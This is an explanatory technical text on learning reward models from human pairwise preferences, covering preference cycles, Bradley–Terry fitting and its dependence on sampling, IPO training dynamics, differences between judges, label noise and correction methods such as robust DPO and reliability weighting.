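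One person can also produce a cycle by changing criteria, for example by judging the first pair on brevity, the next on clarity and the last on accuracy. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses cycles to measure how consistent an annotator is, but notes that this measure assumes fixed criteria. A question as general as "which is better?" lets annotators change criteria between pairs, so a cycle doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

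### Do people's judgements of model answers form cycles?

There is little direct evidence, because ordinary preference data can rarely reveal a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Annotators who rank completions cannot express one. When each pair is labelled separately but only once, cycles can also arise by chance, and they do so a quarter of the time for three equally good completions.

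Failing to find cycles doesn't prove that there are none. Toyoda points out that tests usually assume transitivity, so a small dataset will rarely overturn it. Toyoda's own test assumes the opposite. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C in 60 of 100 comparisons of each pair. The test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed at the usual 5% level, so even 300 labels on three completions would not confirm transitivity.

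Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but don't report how often those preferences form cycles. Most of their material came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the label favours the comment with the higher score, so the labels can't form a cycle. For AI judges, they found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Tripathi and colleagues found 10.8% for a Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters. These figures are for particular models, now mostly superseded, and can't be used as estimates for people.

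The largest body of human evidence is about whole language models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than a single score per language model, so cycles at this level must be weak or rare. But a language model's win rate averages over many prompts, so cycles on individual prompts could cancel out.

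*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined trios of language models in which the first beat the second by majority and the second beat the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept this order in 77% of trios from Chatbot Arena and 57% of trios from a more controlled dataset. The remaining trios are not all cycles, since a majority between two models can come from only a few votes.

Outside language models, researchers have reported cycles in psychology experiments and computer games. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) used data on elections, games and jokes to fit models that allow cycles. In the strongest cycle of one fitted model, each item beat the next at least 59% of the time, compared with 67% in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla.

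### Why the sample decides the ranking

The Bradley–Terry model can fail badly even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a user asks for a birthday message. Completion 1 is funny, completion 2 is warm, and completion 3 is the same warm message with a clumsy sentence added. The choice between funny and warm is a matter of taste, and 55% of people prefer the funny message to either warm one ($p_{12} = p_{13} = 0.55$), while 95% prefer completion 2 to completion 3 ($p_{23} = 0.95$).

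Completion 1 beats both others, so it is the Condorcet winner. But strong transitivity fails, because $p_{13}$ is smaller than $p_{23}$, and no set of rewards fits. Completions 2 and 3 would need equal rewards because they do equally well against completion 1, yet people nearly always prefer completion 2 to completion 3.

To see what the reward model learns instead, suppose that the software draws the two completions in a pair independently, picking completion $i$ with probability $m_i$. With unlimited labels, training minimises

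$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{i,j} m_i m_j \, p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every reward is zero. Working this out and dividing by $m_i$ gives, for each completion $i$,

$$\sum_j m_j \, p_{ij} = \sum_j m_j \, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The left side is the *win rate* $W_i$, the probability that completion $i$ beats an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution $m$. The right side is an increasing function of $r_i$, and it is the same function for every completion. The fitted reward therefore ranks completions by their win rate against $m$.

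In the birthday example, subtracting the win rate of completion 2 from that of completion 1 gives

$$W_1 - W_2 = 0.05\,(m_1 + m_2) - 0.40\,m_3 = 0.05 - 0.45\,m_3$$

The funny message ranks first only if the clumsy one makes up less than 1/9 (about 11%) of the sample. The table assumes that completions 1 and 2 are equally common.

| Share of completion 3 | Win rate of 1 | Win rate of 2 | Win rate of 3 | Ranked first |
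|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.263 | completion 1 |
| 20% | 0.530 | 0.570 | 0.300 | completion 2 |
| 33% (uniform) | 0.533 | 0.633 | 0.333 | completion 2 |

With the same judges answering in the same way, the reward model can favour either the funny or the warm message, depending on how often the base model writes a clumsy sentence. That frequency is irrelevant to which of the two messages people prefer. With uniform sampling, the fitted reward of the warm message is 0.44 higher than that of the funny one. The model then predicts that 39% of people prefer the funny message to the warm one, when 55% do. More labels would make the 39% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 55%.

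*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for uniform sampling. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any sampling distribution and to DPO. The proof requires a model flexible enough to give each completion its own reward, and completions that are drawn independently. If a developer instead selects pairs for efficiency, for example by choosing close contests, each completion faces its own set of opponents, and the ranking need not follow win rates against any common set.

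### Can a developer choose a safe sampling distribution?

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, examined this question for *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains the policy directly on win rates. The trained policy follows the usual formula, with win rates in place of rewards:

$$\pi(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\, e^{\eta W_i}$$

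Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences. For any one set that has a winner, some distribution does. If nearly all sampled completions are the winner, its win rate is close to one half, and every other completion has a lower win rate because it usually loses to the winner. But a developer would have to know the winner, at least roughly, to sample this way. They suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons and leave the method to future work.

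Getting the whole order right is harder. For any number of completions from three up, there are transitive preferences under which the best completion can take any position except last in the learned ranking, depending on the sampling distribution. For some transitive preferences, no sampling distribution that includes every completion reproduces the full order.

Under strong transitivity, if completion $i$ ranks above completion $j$, it does at least as well as $j$ against every opponent, so no mixture of opponents can give $i$ a lower win rate. The sky example meets this condition, so a developer could sample mostly wrong answers or mostly clear ones and still learn the order A, B, C.

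The sampling distribution still affects how strongly IPO favours the top answers. In the sky example, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.21 if the opponents come from the base model, which often gives the wrong answer C. The gap is 0.23 if they come from a trained model that generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.54, 0.43 and 0.03. With $\eta = 10$, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.9 in the first case and 9.8 in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting the sample towards better answers always widens the gap in win rates. A Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't depend on the sample in this way when the labels follow its formula, because the same reward differences then fit any sample.

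### What happens over several rounds

When each trained policy supplies the completions for the next round, the ranking can change even if people's preferences don't. In the birthday message example, with a uniform starting sample, a fixed uniform reference policy and $\eta = 10$, the policy's probabilities for the three messages after one round of IPO are 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The clumsy message now makes up well below 11% of the sample, so the funny message has the highest win rate in the second round. After that round, the probabilities are 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01.

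Here the process settles down, but with a cycle it may not. Chen and colleagues describe repeated training with two more settings. A share $\lambda$ of the sampled completions comes from the current policy, and $\alpha$ measures how far the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (always the latest version). If three completions form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\frac{1}{2} + a$, the policy keeps oscillating when

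$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \eta^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

For Ana, Ben and Carla, $a$ is 1/6. If all completions come from the current policy and the reference is fixed, oscillation starts when $\eta$ exceeds about 10.4. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it starts at about 4.5, and with $\alpha = 1$, it starts at any positive $\eta$. The policy shifts towards the short answer, then towards the thorough answer that beats it, then towards the analogy that beats the thorough one, and so on. Chen and colleagues also prove that the process converges for any preferences if the settings are conservative enough, which in this example with a fixed reference means an $\eta$ below about 6.9.

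Strongly transitive preferences can make the policy collapse onto a single answer, although they don't cause oscillation. With $\alpha = 1$, each round adds to the advantage of the top completion until the policy generates almost nothing else. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close to it when $\eta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ is large. Collapse may be welcome for a question with one correct answer, but for a birthday message it means that every user gets the same one and later comparisons carry no information.

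The experiments used NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, in which people scored answers on several attributes. For each pair among four answers to a prompt, the researchers picked an attribute at random and used the logistic function to turn the score difference into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive cases. They applied the training formula to each case for 3,000 rounds. In the cyclic cases, oscillation grew on average as $\alpha$ or $\eta\lambda$ increased. In the strongly transitive cases, increasing either one reduced the variety of answers almost to zero.

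The human scores are real, but the researchers created the cycles by assigning different attributes to different pairs. Real judges would apply a mixture of criteria to every pair, which would probably produce fewer cycles. The experiment also tracks probabilities over four fixed answers and doesn't train a language model. It therefore confirms how the formula behaves but doesn't show how often a developer would encounter the problem.

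### Differences between judges that the labels hide

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the instructions, the criterion applied that day, or a random error. They prove that the reward model combines these influences by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Averaged over voters and rivals, these points give the candidate's win rate against a uniformly chosen opponent.

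Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. The developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are too rich to qualify and lose 1 unit of reward by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information then changes the average reward by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

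The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. In the birthday example, a judge who wants the funny message to win can lower the win rate of its closest rival, the warm message, by claiming to prefer the clumsy one.

If hidden context acts on every completion like independent noise with the same distribution, the learned reward still ranks completions by their average reward. Ordinary misreadings and slips meet this condition, but it fails when a feature matters a lot to a few people and little to everyone else.

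Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on real data from Anthropic's early preference dataset, in which some people chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
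|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of rewards, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, *distributional preference learning*. The model estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer, and the developer uses a value near the bottom of the range. An answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range and so gets a low score. The improvement comes from using this low value, because when the researchers used the same model without it, the harmful response won 32.1% of the time, more often than under the standard model. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

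### What anonymous pairs cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that no analysis of the labels can recover the average reward without some information about who gave which label. For example, suppose a quarter of judges prefer X to Y by a reward difference of 6, and the rest prefer Y to X by 0.69. X then wins half the comparisons, and its average reward is higher by about 1. If we swap X and Y, each still wins half the comparisons, so the labels are the same, but Y now has the higher average.

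Asking each person twice would show that people differ. They would repeat their first answer about 67% of the time, whereas people who were all indifferent would do so half the time. Asking twice still wouldn't show which side has the strong feelings. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of labels similarly, to estimate how much reward differences vary between people and to approximately correct DPO.

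Full recovery is possible if the developer knows every type of judge and gets a label from each type on every pair. If the developer keeps only the unanimous cases, the odds that all the judges chose X are the product of their individual odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their reward differences. This method discards all the labels on which the judges disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no method of their general kind can use those labels and still be sure of finding the right policy. A developer could use them by instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the models.

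One analysis used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the sampling distribution would matter with realistic differences of opinion. It estimated rewards for people of different political leanings and calculated the win rates of the possible answers. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The answers were survey options rather than chatbot responses, and the calculation assumes that choices within each group follow a logistic formula.

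Some reversals also have little effect. In another of their examples, one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary ranks first although its average reward is 0.33 lower than the others'. But it wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either rival, so its fitted reward is just 0.01 higher. The reward model has lost most of the information about how strongly users prefer each length, and the policy would barely favour any of them.

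### What better sampling can guarantee

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares two ways of choosing pairs of completions when each user gives only one label. *Passive* sampling picks every pair of the $M$ candidate completions equally often. *Policy-adaptive* sampling draws one completion from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest. The aim is a policy that no alternative would beat by more than a small margin within any of several groups of users.

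For a given margin, the number of labels required by the guarantee grows with $M(M-1)/2$ under passive sampling and with $M-1$ under policy-adaptive sampling. With 16 completions, these factors are 120 and 15, an eightfold difference. Policy-adaptive sampling needs fewer labels because it concentrates on completions that the policy is likely to produce, while passive sampling draws uniformly from all of them. These are worst-case guarantees, so the difference in practice could be larger or smaller.

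Neither scheme recovers how strongly people feel. The usual measure of this loss is *distortion*, the average reward of the best possible policy divided by that of the learned one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with rationality parameter $\beta$, the best worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

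This limit is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 1.66 for $\beta = 3$ and 5.0 for $\beta = 10$. It rises with $\beta$ because the more reliably users choose, the less their choices reveal about how much they care. The limit holds for any number of users and any rule for selecting pairs, as long as each user gives one label and nothing else is known about them.

Knowing something about the users helps. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person and let the policy serve different groups differently. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored the groups.

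### Dropping the single score

Another response is to replace the reward with a model of the pairwise probabilities themselves. The simplest version reads both completions and predicts the winner, but comparing $K$ completions this way takes on the order of $K^2$ predictions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a cheaper method that turns each completion into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. In two dimensions, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

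$$s_{ij} = |v_i|\,|v_j| \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where $|v|$ is the length of an arrow and $\theta$ its angle. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each completion beats the next 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

On four datasets of cyclic preferences, the new model predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50–63% correctly. The researchers built these datasets from UltraFeedback ratings by comparing different pairs of answers on different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. A model that gives each answer a single score must get at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 67%. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, which already followed from its mathematical form.

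Results on ordinary preferences are less clear. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the new model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots with each kind of reward model. Those trained with the new model had higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but gave longer answers. When win rates were adjusted for length, the chatbots trained with Bradley–Terry rewards were ahead after the final round in all four settings.

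Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of the arrows. With any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles leave no room for a further answer that beats everything in the cycle. Their model therefore adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part:

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

For the birthday messages, the log-odds are 0.20 for completion 1 over 2, 0.20 for 1 over 3 and 2.94 for 2 over 3. With equal weight on each completion, the rewards are 0.13, 0.91 and −1.05. Subtracting the reward differences from the log-odds leaves a cycle of strength 0.98, running from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. So preferences that don't form a cycle can still have a large cyclic part, and here that part makes completion 1 the majority's choice. A different weighting of the completions would give different rewards, so the reward part alone still depends on the sample.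 On RewardBench 2, the combined model improved on earlier ones by about 1.2 points with a small base model.

Once a developer has pairwise probabilities, there may be no highest-scoring answer to train towards. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For Ana, Ben and Carla, the solution gives each of the three answers a third of the time. For the birthday messages, it always gives the funny one, because that message beats both others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) contrasts this approach with reward models, which cannot represent a Condorcet cycle. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the unrestricted solution is also unaffected by exact duplicates, so extra copies of the clumsy message would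 not change the result.

If the probabilities for every pair are accurate, the result of Nash learning doesn't depend on the sampling distribution. The sample still determines which completions appear and how precisely the developer can estimate each probability. Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of labels favour leaving the information out, so the Nash solution never includes it. Even for the birthday messages, it isn't obvious that a message with a 55% majority is better than one that nearly everyone prefers to its clumsy version.

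### When one score is good enough

The case for keeping the Bradley–Terry model is that its errors may be small where they matter. If one completion beats every opponent more often than another does, the model ranks the two correctly whichever completions are sampled, even if its logistic formula is wrong. A correct answer will usually meet this condition against a wrong one. The model is more likely to misrank answers that people disagree about because their tastes differ.

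Chatbot Arena provides the best human evidence for this defence. Bakshi and colleagues found that the single-score model makes errors much like the one in the birthday example, because votes between closely related language models were more one-sided than their scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large as predicted between different sizes from one generation.

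At a factor of 1.37, a predicted 70% becomes 76%, a much smaller distortion than in the birthday example. Correcting for it improved predictions of held-out votes but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues caution that this may not hold for reward models, which score individual answers to a prompt. They hypothesize that the effect could be stronger there, because two samples from one policy are more closely related than any other pair.

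*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. It reports that cycles typically arise among similar prompts and responses, where ranking two answers wrongly should do little harm if they are also similar in quality. Its developers look for these inconsistent groups and correct or down-weight the labels that contradict a trusted reward model. This makes the data easier to fit, but it can erase real disagreement. If the trusted model gives every answer a single score, its scores will contradict at least one of the three majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Carla, and that preference will be treated as an error.

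## How much does the noise cost, and what reduces it?

In the simplest case, a share $e$ of all labels comes out reversed, whatever the completions are like. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, the labels favour A with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

This is the lapse model with a lapse rate of $2e$, because a random answer is wrong only half the time. The fitted differences are therefore too small, but their order is still correct as long as $e$ is below one half.

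| Share reversed | A's win rate over B | Fitted difference, A − B | Fitted difference, A − C | Labels needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 25 |

The last column is $1/(1-2e)^2$, the approximate factor by which random flips increase the number of labels needed by a training method that corrects for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive it in *Provably Robust DPO*. Going from no reversed labels to 10% increases the number needed by about half, while going from 30% to 40% quadruples it.

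### What random errors do in practice

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports a curve of this shape. A reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies. The researchers added errors to the labels at a known rate, then trained a small model on them with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model at 45% noise but lost to it at 50%.

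*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and much smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers measured the best true reward that best-of-N sampling could reach with each learned model. This reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. When they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The reward still followed the same trend, but less closely. For the smallest model, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2% without noise.

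That figure describes the shape of the curve, which can stay the same even if the whole curve is lower. Bradley–Terry errors also happen mostly on close pairs, where choosing the worse answer does little harm. Still, the slow growth of $\sqrt{\log M}$ suggests why a large dataset can tolerate a lot of noise. If errors made 300,000 labels only as useful as 50,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would drop by about 7%.

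Wrong labels can damage a reward model without much reducing its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the usual check. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels in four public datasets and found accuracy mostly unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but seldom crossed it, as the formula implies. With 30% of labels reversed, most of their reward models kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. The worst kept 79%, which is poor because a model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random.

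Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also measured the score differences. Reversing 10% of the labels in Anthropic's early data lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its average score difference halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and a larger model's halved at about 33%. A perfectly fitted model's would halve at 25% or earlier, so real networks follow the formula only loosely. The correlation between score and length also rose with noise, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30%. Random errors can therefore bias the reward if the network relies more on a simple feature when the better evidence weakens.

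Wu then found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest nearly destroyed it. Human error is less harmful than the second result suggests. People err most on close pairs, but they get them wrong only about half the time, whereas Wu reversed all of them, which amounts to consistent training in the wrong direction.

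### Why biased errors are different

The tolerance for noise in these experiments depends on errors affecting all completions equally. Suppose people reverse 70% of the labels on the tenth of pairs where the muddled answer is much longer than the clear one, and none elsewhere. Only 7% of all labels are wrong, but on the affected pairs A wins just 41% of comparisons and so ranks below B.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulated both kinds of error, at rates from 10% to 40%. The reward was a weighted sum of features, so the paper could measure the angle between the true and learned weights. With correct labels the angle was about 9 degrees. Random flips raised it to 22 degrees, and flips tied to an irrelevant feature raised it to 34.

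Six correction methods reduced the overall error in the weights from 0.63 to about 0.4 under random flips. They did this mainly by restoring the size of the rewards, since the angle hardly changed. Under the feature-dependent flips, the best method reduced the angle only from 34 to 32 degrees.

### Repeated labels or new pairs

Taking the majority of three judges who are each right 80% of the time lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, at three times the cost. The factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ falls from 2.8 to 1.6, so a voted label is worth about 1.7 single ones. That ratio is higher for noisier labels but never exceeds 2.25, which is still less than the threefold cost. By this measure, a developer who can generate completions cheaply would do better to have three new pairs labelled once each, which also covers more prompts.

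Taking a majority vote also discards information. If each vote has a 0.80 probability of favouring the higher-reward completion, three separate votes carry nearly twice as much information about the reward difference as their majority does (0.48 against 0.25). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the majorities would also estimate the difference as 2.15 instead of the true 1.39. It is therefore better to train on all three votes than on their majority.

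Labelling the same comparison more than once makes more sense when reading the prompt takes most of a judge's time, or when the labels will serve as a test set. It is also the only way to find out which judges are reliable.

### Estimating who is reliable

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, revive a method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. Each judge $j$ gets a *confusion matrix* $C^{(j)}$, a table of the probabilities that the judge answers "A", "B" or "tie" when the truth is A, B or a tie. Neither the truth nor the tables are known, so the software estimates them in turn:

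1. Start with provisional tables and a provisional share $\pi_t$ of pairs for each possible truth $t$.
2. For each pair, compute how probable each truth is, given the labels $y_j$ that the judges gave:
$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$
3. Update each judge's table by counting how often the judge gave each answer, weighted by those probabilities. Update the shares $\pi_t$ in the same way.
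4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Ignoring ties, suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better. If the first judge picks A and the other two pick B, the odds that A is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, even though a majority vote would choose B.

Huang and colleagues score each judge's reliability by averaging the diagonal of the judge's table. They then drop the pairs for which a tie is the most probable true label, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable judges agree. The weighting is mild, because a pair with an evenly split vote still gets a weight of one half.

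They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. With DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, since the agreement weights alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only to 35.8%. But a Qwen model trained with DPO lost about a point on Arena-Hard.

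The method also classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote, so some of the improvement may come from training on fewer doubtful pairs. Simply removing the pairs that judges were least confident about achieved about half the gain on Arena-Hard, but little on AlpacaEval 2.

Some of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The method also assumes one true preference per pair, so it gives low scores to careful judges with unusual taste and high scores to workers who copy the same chatbot. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The method still helped in most cases there, but it is unclear whose reliability it had measured.

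### Correcting the loss

When each pair has one label from an unknown person, a developer can still correct for flips in the training loss. Chowdhury and colleagues write $L$ for the usual loss on the recorded label and $L'$ for the loss on the same label reversed, and train on

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the correct label is "A is better than B", with loss $L_A$, and the reversed label has loss $L_B$. The recorded label is correct with probability $1-e$ and then contributes $(1-e)L_A - eL_B$. With probability $e$ it is wrong and contributes $(1-e)L_B - eL_A$. In the average, the $L_B$ terms cancel and the $L_A$ terms add up to $(1-2e)L_A$. Dividing by $1-2e$ gives exactly $L_A$, the loss on the clean label.

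An older remedy, *label smoothing*, replaces the loss $L$ with $(1-e)L + eL'$, where $L'$ is the loss with the label reversed. On average, this is equivalent to a second round of random flips on a share $e$ of the labels, so it further shrinks differences that the original flips have already shrunk.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on 10,000 pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels reversed, using an automatic sentiment score from 0 to 1 as the true reward. Plain DPO reached a reward of 0.88, DPO with smoothing 0.83, and DPO with the corrected loss 0.99, the same as on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first and then applied reinforcement learning, the reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, so smoothing helped there. The task was easy because they had removed pairs with similar scores and every label was equally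 likely to be reversed, which is the kind of noise the corrected loss is designed for.

The corrected loss is right only on average. It adds $e/(1-2e)$ to the size of every label's gradient, so a reversed label pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than it did before the correction. When labels are plentiful, a uniform correction also doesn't change which completion ranks first. It does restore the size of the differences in score between completions, which matters in DPO and reinforcement learning because that size determines how far the policy moves. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected because it depends only on which completion ranks first.

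Later methods try to find the reversed labels individually. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of $p_i$, the probability of the label becomes

$$w_i\,p_i + (1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

A weight of 1 leaves the label unchanged, ½ ignores it, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps most weights at 1, and only labels that the trained model strongly contradicts get lower weights.

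They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 comparisons and measured its win rate against a model trained with plain DPO on unflipped labels.

| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO, a rival method | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
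| Individual weights | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods beat training on clean labels even when 30% of their own labels were reversed, but probably not by finding the errors. The individual weights singled out only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels and did just as well. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were reversed, so part of their advantage must come from something other than correcting reversed labels, perhaps from preventing overconfidence.

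Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can find. Suppose someone knew the true rewards and had to decide from a single label whether it had been reversed, with both cases equally likely beforehand. They would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference and $e$ here is the usual constant. For A against B that is 27%, because the rewards are close enough that a label favouring B may not have been reversed. Identifying every reversed label among 20,000 would require reward differences of about 10.

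*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses biased errors by estimating each label's chance of being wrong from features such as length. This method outperformed uniform corrections in tests with simulated flips of this type. Luo and colleagues point out that it is guaranteed to find the right answer only if its model of the flips is correct. With real labels, someone first has to decide that the effect of length is an error rather than a preference.

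### Asking people to check

A developer can also ask people to label the pairs whose existing labels look suspicious. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with labels from a language model and trains a reward model on them. It then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports the recorded label. The software automatically reverses the labels that the reward model most clearly contradicts, and people label the pairs ranked just above those. The process then repeats. On two datasets, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. It finds errors that stand out from the rest of the data, so it would miss a mistake that the language model makes consistently.

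Asking people to justify their choices is a less promising check. Wu had 50 people compare answers and then explain their choice, but on 200 occasions the screen showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. They didn't report 91% of these swaps, and many praised details found only in the rejected answer. They couldn't see the two answers side by side while explaining, so they might have caught more swaps if the page had shown both again. The result also suggests that people would rarely notice if the software reversed their label.

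### Response time and stated strength

A quick choice may indicate a strong preference. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence that accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option. In the simplest version, the probability of each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time is proportional to

$$\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}$$

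When two completions differ in reward by 6, choosing between them takes 33% as long as when their rewards are equal. At a difference of 10, it takes 20% as long. Decision times could therefore be used to estimate the size of large reward differences, which labels alone barely show.

Treating a fast judgement as a strong preference works better for short video clips than for long answers, where labelers spend most of their time reading and that time depends on the answers' length. A labeler may also be fast because they have stopped reading, so this method would give careless labels the most influence.

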